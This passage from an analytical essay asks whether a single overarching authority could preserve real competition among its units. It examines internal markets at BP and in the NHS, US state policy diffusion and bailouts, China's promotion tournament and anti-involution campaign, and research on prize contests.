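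David Victor and Joshua House interviewed managers and traders for *BP's emissions trading system* (2006) and found that the market deserved less credit than it usually received. No money changed hands when units traded permits. The scheme mainly made managers aware of ways to cut emissions that also saved money, such as wasting less gas. When the market became more expensive than senior managers were willing to accept, they relaxed the emissions limit.

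This was selective intervention again, and here it may have done little harm. BP wanted cheap reductions and got them, so it did not need to make its units pay a high price. But the scheme cannot show whether an internal market would keep working when the target was expensive to meet, because BP never let it become very expensive.

### How the markets did on the five tests

| Internal market | Losers really lose | Newcomers need no approval | Results or users decide | Rivals are independent | Rules stay put |
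|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oticon, 1991–96 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Divisions competing for capital | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| NHS in the 1990s | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly | No |
| NHS after 2006 | Partly | Partly | Mostly, in cities | Mostly | For some years |
| BP, 1998–2001 | No | No | Partly | Mostly | No |

Oticon's employees could leave a weak project for a better one, which gave them some influence over which projects succeeded, but the committee made the final decision. After 2006, NHS hospitals that attracted fewer patients lost income but seldom closed. Independent hospitals that met the required standards and accepted the fixed price could enter the market without persuading an official that their approach was better. At BP, a unit that ran short of permits paid nothing for them.

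The 2006 NHS market came closest to real competition and has the best evidence of a benefit. That is encouraging for a singleton, because it suggests that rivalry can improve organisations that the overseer seldom allows to close. But the measured gain came from better treatment of a well-understood condition. None of the five markets was a good test of whether people could pursue an idea that everyone in charge thought was wrong.

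A firm that cannot keep its promise to stay out of a unit's affairs can also sell the unit, and a court will then protect the buyer from the former parent. Oticon spun off the production of some inexpensive, low-technology hearing aids, although it kept financial control even of those. A singleton could sell a business to its own citizens, but it could still change the law that made the sale binding.

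## Do states inside one country really compete?

A federal country protects its units better than a firm or a health service does. An American state has its own taxes, elections and courts, and Washington cannot merge it with another state without its consent. If real rivalry can survive under one authority, it should survive among states like these. Economists use the term "jurisdictional competition" when cities, states or provinces compete for people, capital or revenue, or when their officials compete for promotion.

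### Choosing a town

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Tiebout. A government that asks people how much they value parks or policing will get poor answers, because people understate their wishes to avoid the tax. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. If towns offer different services at different tax rates, each household can move to the town that suits it best. The model makes seven assumptions:

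- People can move freely.
- They know what every town offers and charges.
- There are many towns.
- Nobody has to live near a job.
- No town's services help or harm another town.
- Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident.
- Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it do the opposite.

Moving is expensive in practice. If it costs a household 6,000, and the household expects to stay in its next home for ten years, its present town can waste up to 600 of the household's money a year before leaving becomes worthwhile. But a few well-informed people may be enough to keep a town from wasting money. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, drawing on a survey of over 500 households, argues that movers who compare towns create pressure that benefits everyone else too.

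Competition works less well when one town's policy affects another. In Tiebout's examples, a town gains if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and loses if its neighbour neglects law enforcement. A town that stops spraying can cut its taxes and attract residents while the disease spreads next door. Tiebout thought large effects of this kind might justify some form of integration, but he warned that a merged police force could leave one town with less protection than before.

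A singleton could improve this market by paying people's moving costs, publishing comparisons of towns, and charging towns for the harm they do to others, but it could also take a successful town's money.

### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to take

The political scientist Barry Weingast built a theory around this danger. A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that federalism helped England and the United States to escape the dilemma. His "market-preserving federalism" has five conditions:

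- At least two levels of government rule the same people, each with its own defined powers.
- Something stronger than the centre's goodwill protects each level's autonomy.
- Lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating their economies.
- Goods and people can cross internal borders freely.
- Lower governments face a hard budget constraint.

If all five hold, a state that taxes too heavily or seizes property will lose firms to its neighbours, and the centre cannot easily seize the property itself. Weingast's historical case is suggestive, but England and the United States had many other advantages. In an earlier version, Weingast also credited part of China's success to the political basis of its reforms.

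A singleton could meet most of these conditions by passing laws. Protecting provincial autonomy is much harder, because a singleton can by definition defeat any threat to its supremacy, including a province that resists losing its powers. A world republic in which the provinces jointly controlled the top level could protect autonomy more easily than a single ruling machine, since the provinces could vote down attempts to remove their powers.

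### Do states learn from one another?

In 1932 Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could try "novel social and economic experiments" without putting the rest of the country at risk. Cai and Treisman (2007) report in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that lawyers have since used this idea of states as laboratories to defend state control of matters such as medical marijuana and physician-assisted suicide.

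There is some evidence that American states learn from each other's policies. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied changes that states made to their children's health insurance programmes from 1998 to 2001. States were more likely to copy others that had succeeded in reducing the share of poor children without insurance. They also tended to copy states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours. But they paid more attention to evidence of success when a change would cut costs than when it would raise them.

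Health insurance for children may be an unusually favourable case, because success is easy to measure. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they measured whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict. They tested similarity separately by location, by population and economy, by voting, and by the party in control.

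Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was adoption by nearby states. Its coefficient hardly changed, from 0.36 in the 1970s to 0.42 in the 2010s. Over the same period, the coefficient for adoption by states that voted similarly rose from 0.10 to 0.48. By the 2010s the strongest predictor, at 0.64, was adoption by states where the same party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature. At that value, strong clustering among such states would raise a 5% yearly chance of adoption to about 9%.

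To expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, the federal government offered to pay states the whole cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican states adopted the expansion later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited. When Medicaid began in 1966, with a somewhat less generous subsidy, a state's politics did not predict how quickly it joined.

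DellaVigna and Kim do not claim that these patterns prove cause and effect, and for most policies they could not observe whether the policy worked. But they found that when one party gained full control of a state after 2000, the state became more likely to pass laws that party favoured. Grumbach (2018), in *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, found that state policies grew further apart and more closely tied to party control between 1970 and 2014. Fifty legally separate governments can therefore act much like two, so an overseer that counted each province as an independent experiment would overestimate how many it had.

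Another reason to keep many provinces is that DellaVigna and Kim found no evidence that richer or more populous states were more likely to adopt a policy first. California was first most often, but Connecticut also ranked near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. An overseer that let only its largest and best-funded provinces experiment would probably miss many new policies.

### Copying for free

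A state may have little reason to risk an experiment if it can wait and copy other states' results, a problem Brandeis did not address. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models this problem, with states choosing both whether to experiment and which policy to try.

Suppose a new policy costs 9 to test, works one time in three and is then worth 36 to any state that uses it. A state on its own expects to gain 12 from the test, so it will run it. Now suppose an identical neighbour is also testing a policy, and either state can copy the other for free. The state's own test makes a difference only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens two times in nine. The test is then worth only 8 to the state, less than it costs, so the state will wait. But the test would also be worth 8 to the neighbour, so the two states together lose an expected 16 to save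 9.

Copying is less tempting when the states differ. Let *D* be how much worse the neighbour's policy would suit a state than its own. If both tests succeed, which happens one time in nine, the state can keep its own policy and save *D*. It will run its test if

8 + D/9 ≥ 9

so *D* must be at least 9. This gives each state an odd incentive. It can discourage its neighbour from waiting by testing a policy that the neighbour would dislike, even if another policy would suit the state itself better. Callander and Harstad show that when states are fairly similar, both may do this, although both would be better off if they could agree to stop. The states then learn less from each other than they could.

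### How the centre can help

Callander and Harstad add a weak central government that waits for the results of the states' experiments and then imposes one policy on both states. It does not choose the experiments. If only one policy has worked, the government chooses that one. If both have worked or both have failed, each state's preferred policy is equally likely to be chosen.

A state that does not experiment now risks having to use its neighbour's policy even if that policy has failed. Its own success would save it from this half the time when the neighbour has also succeeded, and would remove the risk entirely when the neighbour has failed. The condition becomes

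8 + D/6 ≥ 9

so *D* only has to be 6. The states no longer need to make their policies so unattractive to each other. Imposing one policy is wasteful by the time the results are in, because each state could have kept whatever suited it, but the prospect of it improves the earlier experiments.

In the model, the weak centre can help only if an experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed. Even then, it loses its advantage when there are many states, because one of them will probably succeed anyway. If each experiment has a one-in-three chance of success, full independence is already better with three states.

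A payment from the copier to the inventor works better. For the two identical states, a payment of 3 is enough. A state that succeeds alone receives 3, and a state that succeeds alongside its neighbour saves the 3 it would have paid to copy. Since a state succeeds one time in three, the payment raises the value of testing from 8 to 9. Callander and Harstad find that the right payment can produce the best possible result while the states make every decision and the centre only makes sure that copiers pay.

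In the model, a benevolent and powerful centre could also achieve the best result directly, by telling each state when to experiment and with what. This supports having a singleton, because independent countries have no one to make them pay for copying each other's policies or to order a useful experiment that nobody wants to fund. But in the model, everyone knows how likely a policy is to work and agrees afterwards on whether it did. A singleton that ordered experiments would have to know the odds of success for untried policies, while one that enforced payments could let the states judge for themselves.

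Real central governments have sometimes penalized states that try a policy first. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, described health reform bills that offered states over 90% of the cost of covering new groups of poor families. States that already covered those groups would keep receiving the usual federal share, averaging 55%. A state that expected this would have good reason to wait for federal money before expanding coverage.

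Imposing the best policy everywhere also tends to end the experiments. Callander and Harstad suggest that this is why the United States gave welfare policy back to the states in the 1990s, when the federal government seemed to have run out of ideas.

### Do states race to the bottom?

Competition might also lead states to give up taxes and standards that all of them would like to keep. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) describes how competition can both encourage and discourage new policies. States introduced lotteries after their residents started crossing state lines to buy tickets, while lawmakers may hesitate to adopt labour or environmental rules if they fear that businesses will leave.

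Falling tax rates alone do not prove that states are racing, because they may all be reacting to the same national events. Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson (2017), in *Tax Competition among U.S. States*, tried to separate the two explanations using taxes on capital in 48 states from 1965 to 2006. When they ignored national events or assumed that states respond at once, states appeared to cut their rates when others did. When they accounted for both national events and delayed responses, they found that a state tended to raise its rate after others cut theirs.

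When other states cut their taxes on capital, some capital leaves for those states, and the state it leaves needs a higher rate to pay for the same services. The opposite happens when other states raise their taxes. This weakens the case for a central minimum tax on capital, but the same reasoning does not apply to pollution, because the people harmed may live in another state and have no vote in the one responsible.

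### Refusing to rescue a state

Weingast's requirement of a hard budget constraint raises the commitment problem again, this time for governments. The United States has at different times rescued indebted states and let them default. In 1790 Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, persuaded Congress to take over the states' debts from the War of Independence. In the 1830s many states borrowed heavily for canals, railways and banks. By early 1843, after a long slump, eight states and the Territory of Florida had stopped paying their creditors.

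Congress refused a second rescue, even though European bankers had become unwilling to lend to the federal government, which had not itself defaulted. Mississippi disowned its bonds and never repaid them, but most of the defaulting states raised taxes and eventually resumed payment. Many states soon wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

Other central governments have bailed out indebted states. In 1992 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the federation and the other states had to help Bremen and Saarland, which were heavily indebted, and special federal payments began in 1994. The court rejected a similar claim from Berlin in 2006, but from 2011 Berlin and four other states received aid in return for reducing their deficits. Brazil's federal government took over or refinanced state debts three times between 1989 and 1997.

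In *Hamilton's Paradox* (2006), Jonathan Rodden compares these cases and argues that lenders look at how a state pays its bills. A state that lives on its own taxes can raise them when it gets into trouble, so the centre can plausibly refuse to help. German states have little control over their tax rates and depend on shared revenue, so voters and creditors hold the federation responsible. Brazil's states raised much more of their own money, but their governors influenced votes that presidents needed in Congress. Local taxes make it easier for the centre to refuse a bailout, but they are not enough if the debtors have power over the centre.

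In the 1840s, American states had their own taxes, and the federal government paid for few of their services. Most states had not defaulted, and their taxpayers did not want to pay for those that had. Many of the creditors were British and could not vote in American elections.

A singleton might not need any province's votes, which would make it easier to refuse a bailout than it was for Brazil's presidents. In other ways, refusing would be harder than it was for Congress. A singleton would have no foreign creditors, so every loss would fall on someone in its care. If it guaranteed everyone a decent standard of living, people would also expect it to step in when a province could no longer pay its teachers.

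The singleton could treat a failing province like a failing firm, protecting the people but letting the organisation fail. It would pay the teachers itself and let the province default on its creditors. The officials responsible would have to lose control of the services the singleton had taken over. This would work only if the provinces kept substantial taxes of their own, and a singleton might be tempted to centralise those taxes because it could collect them more efficiently.

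## What did China gain and lose by ranking its regions against one another?

The leader of a Chinese province answers to the superiors who appointed him, rather than to voters as an American governor does. In *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, Xu (2011) calls this system "regionally decentralized authoritarian". The central government controls appointments and promotions, but provinces, cities and counties run most of the economy. They accounted for nearly 70% of public spending, according to a 2002 World Bank estimate. A leader whose region grew faster than others gained power and was more likely to be promoted, so the regions were in effect competing in a tournament, with rewards based on rank.

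China's economy grew by 4.4% a year before the reforms of 1978 and by 9.5% a year in the three decades after them. Xu gives regional competition much of the credit. Many local governments raised growth by helping firms outside the state sector, and these firms became the economy's main source of growth from the mid-1980s. But China began the reforms poorer than the average African country and with almost no foreign trade, so it had a lot of room to catch up, and the growth figures alone can't show how much regional competition added.

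### Why the centre could rank provinces

An overseer that wants to reward effort has to separate it from luck. Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*, explain how comparing similar regions helps. Suppose a region's growth depends on its leader's effort and on luck, such as a change in the world price of oil. If the same luck affects the region next door, the overseer can use the neighbour's result to remove it. When luck varies equally in both regions, with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance that remains after the comparison is

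σ²(1 − ρ²)

The difference in growth is very informative about effort at a correlation of 0.9, where only 19% of the variance remains, but nearly useless at 0.3, where 91% remains.

The Soviet Union ran its economy through about sixty specialised ministries. Ranking the steel minister against the mining minister would have revealed little about either, because a bad year in steel might have causes that never affected mining. Since 1958, China has instead relied on fairly self-sufficient regions that produce similar goods, a contrast Qian and Xu drew in 1993. Using data on 520 Chinese state firms, Maskin and colleagues found that regions were easier to compare than industries. They also found rankings for growth, output and foreign investment everywhere in China, down to townships and villages.

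The method discourages variety, which is a drawback for an overseer that also wants it. A province that built a very different kind of economy would be affected less by the same good and bad luck as its neighbours, so its leader's effort would be harder to judge. An official who wants promotion therefore does better to excel at what everyone else is doing.

When firms compete for customers, each customer decides what makes a product good, and a firm can succeed by pleasing people its rivals ignore. In China's tournament, by contrast, one superior chose the measure, judged the results and picked the winner. A mayor whose residents wanted cleaner air gained nothing by providing it if superiors counted only growth, and the residents could not vote for someone else. Xu notes that officials with several tasks deliberately neglected some of them.

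### Did growth win promotion?

A tournament motivates people only if they believe that results will affect their careers. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) followed the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. The finding held up in various checks and became the standard evidence that the tournament existed.

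*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) studied members of the party's Central Committee instead and found that ties to powerful leaders mattered more to their advancement than economic growth did. In this account, a rising politician helps his followers win posts, and they support him in struggles within the party.

One of the two studies looked at government and party posts in the provinces, while the other looked at rank in the national party. The evidence is more consistent for lower-level leaders. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) summarises the research as showing some link between growth and promotion for provincial leaders, and a more robust effect of growth on careers at lower levels, though that effect is not always a promotion. *Incentive or Selection?*, which covered the leaders of 335 cities from 1999 to 2009, found that faster growth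 relative to other places significantly improved their chances of promotion.

Later work therefore supports the idea of a promotion tournament more strongly for city and county leaders than for candidates for national office. This makes sense if city leaders pose no threat to national leaders, while provincial leaders may soon become their rivals or allies. Even the evidence on cities doesn't fully prove that growth caused promotions, because superiors may have sent officials they already favoured to places that were about to grow.

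### Trying policies in a few places first

Provinces and cities also competed to test reforms, and Xu reports that almost all successful reforms began as local experiments. The best-known experiments were the special economic zones, where the government allowed market policies that it did not yet allow elsewhere. Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, became one in 1980, and Shanghai's Pudong district followed in the 1990s. Reformers could build a new system beside the old one without first persuading the whole country, and a failure would have done limited damage. But each zone tried many policies at once, so reformers could not tell from its success which policies had worked. They also could not tell whether Shenzhen's policies would work in an inland city far from Hong Kong.

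Most trials were narrower. A ministry would test one policy in a few places, often expand the trial in stages, and then either extend the policy nationwide or quietly drop it. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 46% of the completed ones never became national policy, so the central government rejected many ideas it had thought promising.

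The body that coordinates many of these experiments says test sites should be fairly representative of the country. But 80.7% of the experiments took place in sites that were richer on average than the places left out. The difference was statistically significant in about half of all the experiments.

The choice of trial sites can make a harmful policy look successful. Suppose a policy raises growth by 2 percentage points in the richest quarter of counties and lowers it by 1 point everywhere else. Across all counties, it lowers growth by an average of a quarter of a point, but a trial in only the rich counties would show a gain of 2 points.

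Careers explain part of the bias towards rich sites. Local politicians involved in a successful trial were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more trials when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. Ministries also assigned 28.8% more experiments to a province when a new minister had previously worked there. Wang and Yang estimate that such conflicts between the centre's interests and those of its officials account for nearly half of the bias. Part of the rest arose because the centre avoided places with recent political unrest.

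Local leaders also spent extra money to help their trials succeed. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant field by more than 5%, and the increase was greater where the leader had better promotion prospects. When a policy went national, other counties did not increase their spending on it.

The centre did not fully account for any of this. If a test county's income from land doubled in one year for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. If a new local leader had one standard deviation more to gain from promotion than his predecessor, the chance rose by 7.1 percentage points. Once policies went national, their average effect on growth outside the test sites was 74% smaller than in the trials. Wang and Yang (2025) reach the same main conclusions in the version of the study published in the *Journal of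 Political Economy*.

One long experiment suggests how later rounds of a trial can correct a misleading first result. In 2003, provinces began to manage some counties' finances directly, bypassing the cities in between. The first test counties were unusually rich and did well, but later rounds included many poorer counties, whose economies did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that the policy would have helped some counties and hurt others, with no net effect nationwide. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it to the whole country.

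China avoided the problem in Callander and Harstad's model, where states wait for others to experiment and then copy them. The hope of promotion gave officials a reason to experiment first, and Wang and Yang think it may even have produced too many experiments. But it also gave officials a reason to make every experiment look good. A singleton could choose its test sites by lottery and forbid extra spending. Extra effort would be harder to forbid, since the people running a trial know they are being watched. Rewarding officials for accurately forecasting a policy's effects elsewhere might help, because a well-documented failure could then advance their careers too.

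The centre can also reduce experimentation unintentionally. New trials peaked at 76 in 2013 and had fallen by nearly half by 2020, partly because several ministries took direct control of local staff and budgets and then ran fewer experiments. Wang and Yang do not compare China's record with what would have happened if the government had imposed its policies untested, so their findings do not support abandoning trials.

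### What officials did to win

Officials could raise growth honestly or in ways that left the country worse off. China Policy's *tournaments of a regional tiger* (2015) points out that gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, counts both construction and demolition, so an official could improve his score by putting up a building and again by knocking it down.

Local officials could also compete for promotion by taking farmland from villagers and selling developers the right to use it, which brought in revenue, investment and GDP. *Bureaucrat promotion land expropriation and economic performance* (2021) compared party secretaries who had more and fewer rivals. Those with fewer rivals had a stronger incentive to compete. When the number of rivals was one standard deviation lower, people in the secretary's area were 14% more likely to lose land. Many of the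 seizures were illegal. Satellite images showed brighter lights and faster urban growth where incentives were stronger, so the tournament did produce real building, but partly by harming villagers.

Other officials faked their numbers. In 2017 the government of Liaoning, a province in the north-east, admitted that cities and counties there had faked fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014. This is predictable when superiors rely on reports from the people they are ranking. But even accurate figures would not have stopped officials from building things nobody needed.

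Xu also lists regional protection among the costs. The contest was supposed to create markets, but it gave provincial leaders a reason to keep out their neighbours' goods, since doing so could improve their own province's figures. This breaks Weingast's condition that goods should cross internal borders freely.

Regions also copied one another's industries and kept them going. Suppose each of twenty provinces has a car factory, but the market can support only ten at a profit. If all twenty run, each factory loses 5 a year but brings its province jobs and taxes worth 8. A province that covers the loss still gains 3, so none closes its factory, and together they gain 60. If ten closed, the other ten might each earn a profit of 20 on top of the jobs and taxes worth 8, raising the provinces' total gain to 280. All twenty could then be better off if those that kept their factories compensated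 the rest. This example leaves out car buyers, who would pay more for fewer cars, so it explains why the provinces would want such a deal but doesn't show that the deal would be good for the country.

Local governments funded much of this spending by borrowing through separate financing companies. NDTV's *Why China Is Producing More, Selling Cheaper*, an opinion piece from October 2026, describes their hidden debt as an older problem underlying the country's falling stock market. An official who expects to move on after a few years gets the credit for a new factory and leaves the repayments to a successor. According to a profile by INET, an economics research institute, Xu's theory predicts that regional competition can motivate officials only during a transitional period, after which the institutions have to change.

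### The campaign against involution

The Chinese government is now trying to stop a race that its own tournament helped to start. Firms undercut one another until nobody makes a profit, especially in solar panels, electric cars, batteries and food delivery. Officials call these price wars *neijuan*, a word that had become slang for exhausting, pointless competition. Its English equivalent is "involution", which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz used in 1963 for Javanese rice farming, which absorbed more and more labour without producing more per person.

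In July 2024 the Politburo, a leading party body, called on industries to discipline themselves and avoid "involution-style" competition. Officials held closed meetings with companies, warned the worst offenders and collected promises of restraint. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in autumn 2026, in *Does China’s Anti-involution Campaign Finally Have Teeth?*, that this had achieved little. By then the solar industry had lost money for about fourteen quarters in a row. Carmakers' profit margins had fallen from nearly 8% in 2017 to about 1.5% in the first half of 2026. As in the Tullock contest, each firm gained by breaking the truce, so unenforced promises were unlikely to last.

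The government also revised its Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which since October 2025 has forbidden online platforms to force their sellers to price below cost. At a September 2026 briefing reported in *如何整治“内卷式”竞争？* (2026), officials said they were still revising the Price Law and planned to revise the rules against dumping, which means selling below cost to drive out rivals. The market regulator said it had handled 29,000 cases of cheap, substandard goods by the end of August, but that figure is little evidence about price wars between makers of good products. The regulator also promised cost investigations and price inspections for firms that lead "malicious" price cutting. According to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026), it wants companies to improve quality and efficiency instead.

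The ban on selling below cost had been hard to enforce because firms could choose how to calculate cost. Some left discounts out of their revenue figures, and others omitted shipping or warranties. In September 2026 two agencies issued a common method for judging whether a manufacturer was dumping (Yu, *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*, 2026). Regulators should normally use the firm's own cost of making the product. If they cannot calculate this, they should use the industry average and allow for a somewhat lower figure (Xinhua, *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products*, 2026).

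Other measures target the money that keeps price wars going. Large carmakers used to pay their suppliers after about 170 days, in effect taking free loans from them. Under pressure from regulators, they have promised to pay within 60 days. From April 2027 the government will also reduce the tax rebate on exports of electric and other "new energy" vehicles from 13% to 9%. Trivium China's *Beijing’s Involution Toolkit* predicts that this will wipe out the thin margins on many mass-market models and force exporters to raise their prices. It adds that the outcome depends on enforcement, since firms have found loopholes before.

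The campaign has not clearly affected prices so far. Xinhua reported that it was showing results, and that factory-gate prices rose 0.4% in August 2026 after falling 0.7% in July. They were up 5% in September, but NDTV attributes this to higher oil prices after the war with Iran and to demand for computer chips. Vedomosti's *Производственная активность в Китае снижается второй месяц подряд* (2026) reported that by the end of November a gauge of producers' prices had dropped to its lowest level in more than a year, and manufacturing was still shrinking. The newest rules had been in force for less than three months, so it is early to judge them, but this is a poor result for a campaign more than two years old.

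The government has also kept putting off cuts in capacity, according to Trivium China. Cuts would mean choosing which factories to close, and local governments would lose out. A report by the Berlin think tank MERICS, summarised in Hoje Macau's *Guerras de preços na China reforçam domínio mundial das tecnologias verdes* (2026), concludes that the campaign has left the structural causes in place. Local officials still have reasons to support important loss-making firms, which provide growth, jobs and tax revenue. The soft budget constraint therefore persists, even though the central government now wants less of what it used to reward.

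### Ruinous race or ordinary competition?

Another view is that most of this is ordinary competition during a slump. Falling prices are a sign that an industry has too many factories and that the least efficient should leave. They also give buyers cheaper cars and solar panels. In CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China’s Domestic Demand Problem*, Li Wei argues that the deeper problem is weak demand at home, not excess production. House prices have fallen by about 30% since 2021, and retail sales grew only 1.1% in the year to September 2026. If households start spending again, some of today's surplus factories may prove useful.

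Selling below cost isn't proof of a destructive race either. Suppose a car costs 70 in materials and labour, plus 30 for its share of the factory. If the market price falls to 80, the firm loses 20 on each car it sells. But it has already paid for the factory, so it would lose 30 by not making the car. A sensible firm keeps selling at 80 until demand recovers or the factory wears out. If regulators include the factory's cost and forbid any price below 100, they may leave the factory idle.

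Whether the price floor is based on a firm's own cost or the industry average also matters. An efficient firm that can make a car for 85 may charge 85 if the floor is its own cost. If the floor is 5% below an industry average of 100, the firm must charge at least 95. Buyers then pay 10 more than necessary, and rivals with costs of 95 survive because of the rule. The firm's own cost is therefore the better standard, as the Chinese notice recognises, but cheap land or loans from a local government reduce a firm's recorded costs, so a subsidised firm can look efficient.

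The Chinese government justifies intervening by arguing that price wars hurt quality, so that bad products drive out good ones. This is plausible where buyers cannot judge quality, as in the first NHS market. It fits less well with the success of Chinese exports. MERICS found that Chinese green technologies cost 30% to 50% less than European products of comparable quality, and that Chinese firms supplied at least three quarters of the solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles sold worldwide in 2025.

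Both views are partly right. The low prices come mostly from ordinary competition, and they benefit buyers. But an unusual number of firms can keep losing money without closing, and the tournament among officials helps explain that, along with national industrial policy and weak demand. If so, regulating prices doesn't address the underlying causes. The centre could do more by refusing to cover local debts and by judging officials on the losses and debts they leave behind as well as on growth.

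MERICS expects Beijing to keep regarding its approach as a success overall for as long as ruthless competition at home wins world markets for Chinese firms. A singleton would have no foreign markets to win, so it would not share this reason for hesitating to curb such competition.

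## Can prizes and contests replace a market of rivals?

China's leaders ranked their officials mainly on economic growth, a measure so broad that officials could improve it in harmful ways. An overseer could instead offer a prize for a specific result, such as a vaccine or a better engine, and let contestants choose how to achieve it. If such contests worked well enough, a singleton might get its inventions without a market of rival firms.

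### Paying by rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out when it makes sense to pay people by rank. In their simplest case, two equally able workers each produce an output that depends on effort and luck, and the employer cannot tell how much of it was luck. The better performer receives a prize of W₁ and the other receives W₂, however close the result. Each worker adds effort until

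cost of one more unit of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g

where g is the amount by which that unit raises the chance of winning.

Suppose each unit of effort produces output worth 10, and each is harder for the worker than the last, so that the worker would need about 10 in compensation for the tenth. Ten units is then the best amount. If one more unit raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, a gap of 200 between the prizes makes that unit worth 10 to the worker, who will therefore choose ten units. The employer can pay the winner 200 and the loser nothing and still break even, because the two workers together produce 200 on average. If luck mattered twice as much, an extra unit of effort would raise the chance of winning by only 2.5 points, and the gap would have to be 400.

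Paying each worker 10 per unit of output would produce the same effort. A contest has the advantage when it costs less to see who did better than to measure what each person produced. Lazear and Rosen suggest that this is why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president. The prospect of that salary motivates everyone below, even though the new president's skills have not tripled.

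Lazear and Rosen show that a bonus for beating a fixed standard can work as well as a prize for beating another person, so an overseer that only wants effort may not need rivals. Their model also relies on employers competing for workers. An employer that sets the gap between prizes too wide pushes its workers to exhaustion and loses them to employers with gentler contests. A singleton that made this mistake would have no rival employers to lose workers to, so competition would not correct it.

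### Why a sponsor may want few entrants

*Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) argues that research is hard to buy under an ordinary contract because the buyer cannot observe how much work researchers do and a court cannot verify how good the result is. A contest gets around this problem because the sponsor promises a fixed sum to whoever produces the best result, and a court can at least check that the sponsor paid somebody.

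In Taylor's model, each firm can pay for one trial per period, and the quality of the result is random. Firms keep their best result and stop when it is good enough. As more firms enter, each has a smaller chance of winning and does less research. Taylor concludes that the contest's sponsor should limit the number of firms and charge an entry fee.

The sponsor then has to decide whom to admit. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) proposes an auction in which every firm pays its bid whether or not it gets in. The best-qualified firms have the most to gain from entering, so they bid the most, and the sponsor does not have to judge their abilities or ideas. In some models of this kind, the ideal number of contestants is two.

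Setup costs help explain such a low number. Suppose a sponsor wants 40 trials that cost 1 each, and every entrant must first spend 12 on a laboratory. Two entrants would spend 64 in total, while eight would spend 136, and the prize has to cover these costs on average or nobody will enter. But this calculation treats all trials as equally useful, whoever runs them. If nobody knows which method works, eight laboratories may try eight methods instead of two.

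In *Acquisition Reform*, Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) tested Taylor's model on 103 people from undergraduate classes, who paid to draw numbers between 0 and 999 and competed for a prize. Individuals varied a lot, but on average the groups behaved much as the model predicts. In long contests with many entrants, total spending sometimes became excessive, and the researchers warn that a sponsor could bankrupt useful firms this way. However, the participants knew the odds of every draw, which people doing research seldom do.

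### What more entrants did in software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied real programmers doing something closer to research. TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions, divided its contestants into virtual rooms of up to 20. Everyone had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, but people competed mainly against others in their own room. An automatic system tested the programs.

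The rooms varied in size, partly because some people who had registered did not turn up. This let the economists compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for the contestants' skill. They had 9,661 such comparisons, on 645 problems, from contests held between 2001 and 2007. Nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 contestants.

They measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields of knowledge it drew on. One problem, about stacking playing cards over the edge of a table, needed only simple mathematics, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another, about basketball strategy, combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 produced a program that passed the tests.

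| Effect of one more contestant, in points | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems in one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems in several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283, so five extra contestants lowered it by roughly 8%. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as lost effort, although they could observe only scores. The best score hardly changed overall, because extra contestants also made it more likely that someone would find an unusually good solution. The loss of effort mattered more on problems in one field, while the best score rose slightly with extra contestants on problems in several fields. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but judging by the reported standard errors, the 2.2-point gain on problems in several fields could be due to chance.

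The effect on effort also depends on how skilled the contestants are. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* reports that among 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests, most people did worse as rivals were added, while the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* gives a theoretical reason. With more entrants, the best rival is likely to be better, so an expert has to work harder to win.

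These results support opening a contest to everyone when nobody knows how to solve the problem and limiting entry when the method is familiar. They cannot show whether two contestants would do better than fifteen. The contests were also unusually easy to judge because the organisers had written hundreds of test cases for each problem before anyone started work.

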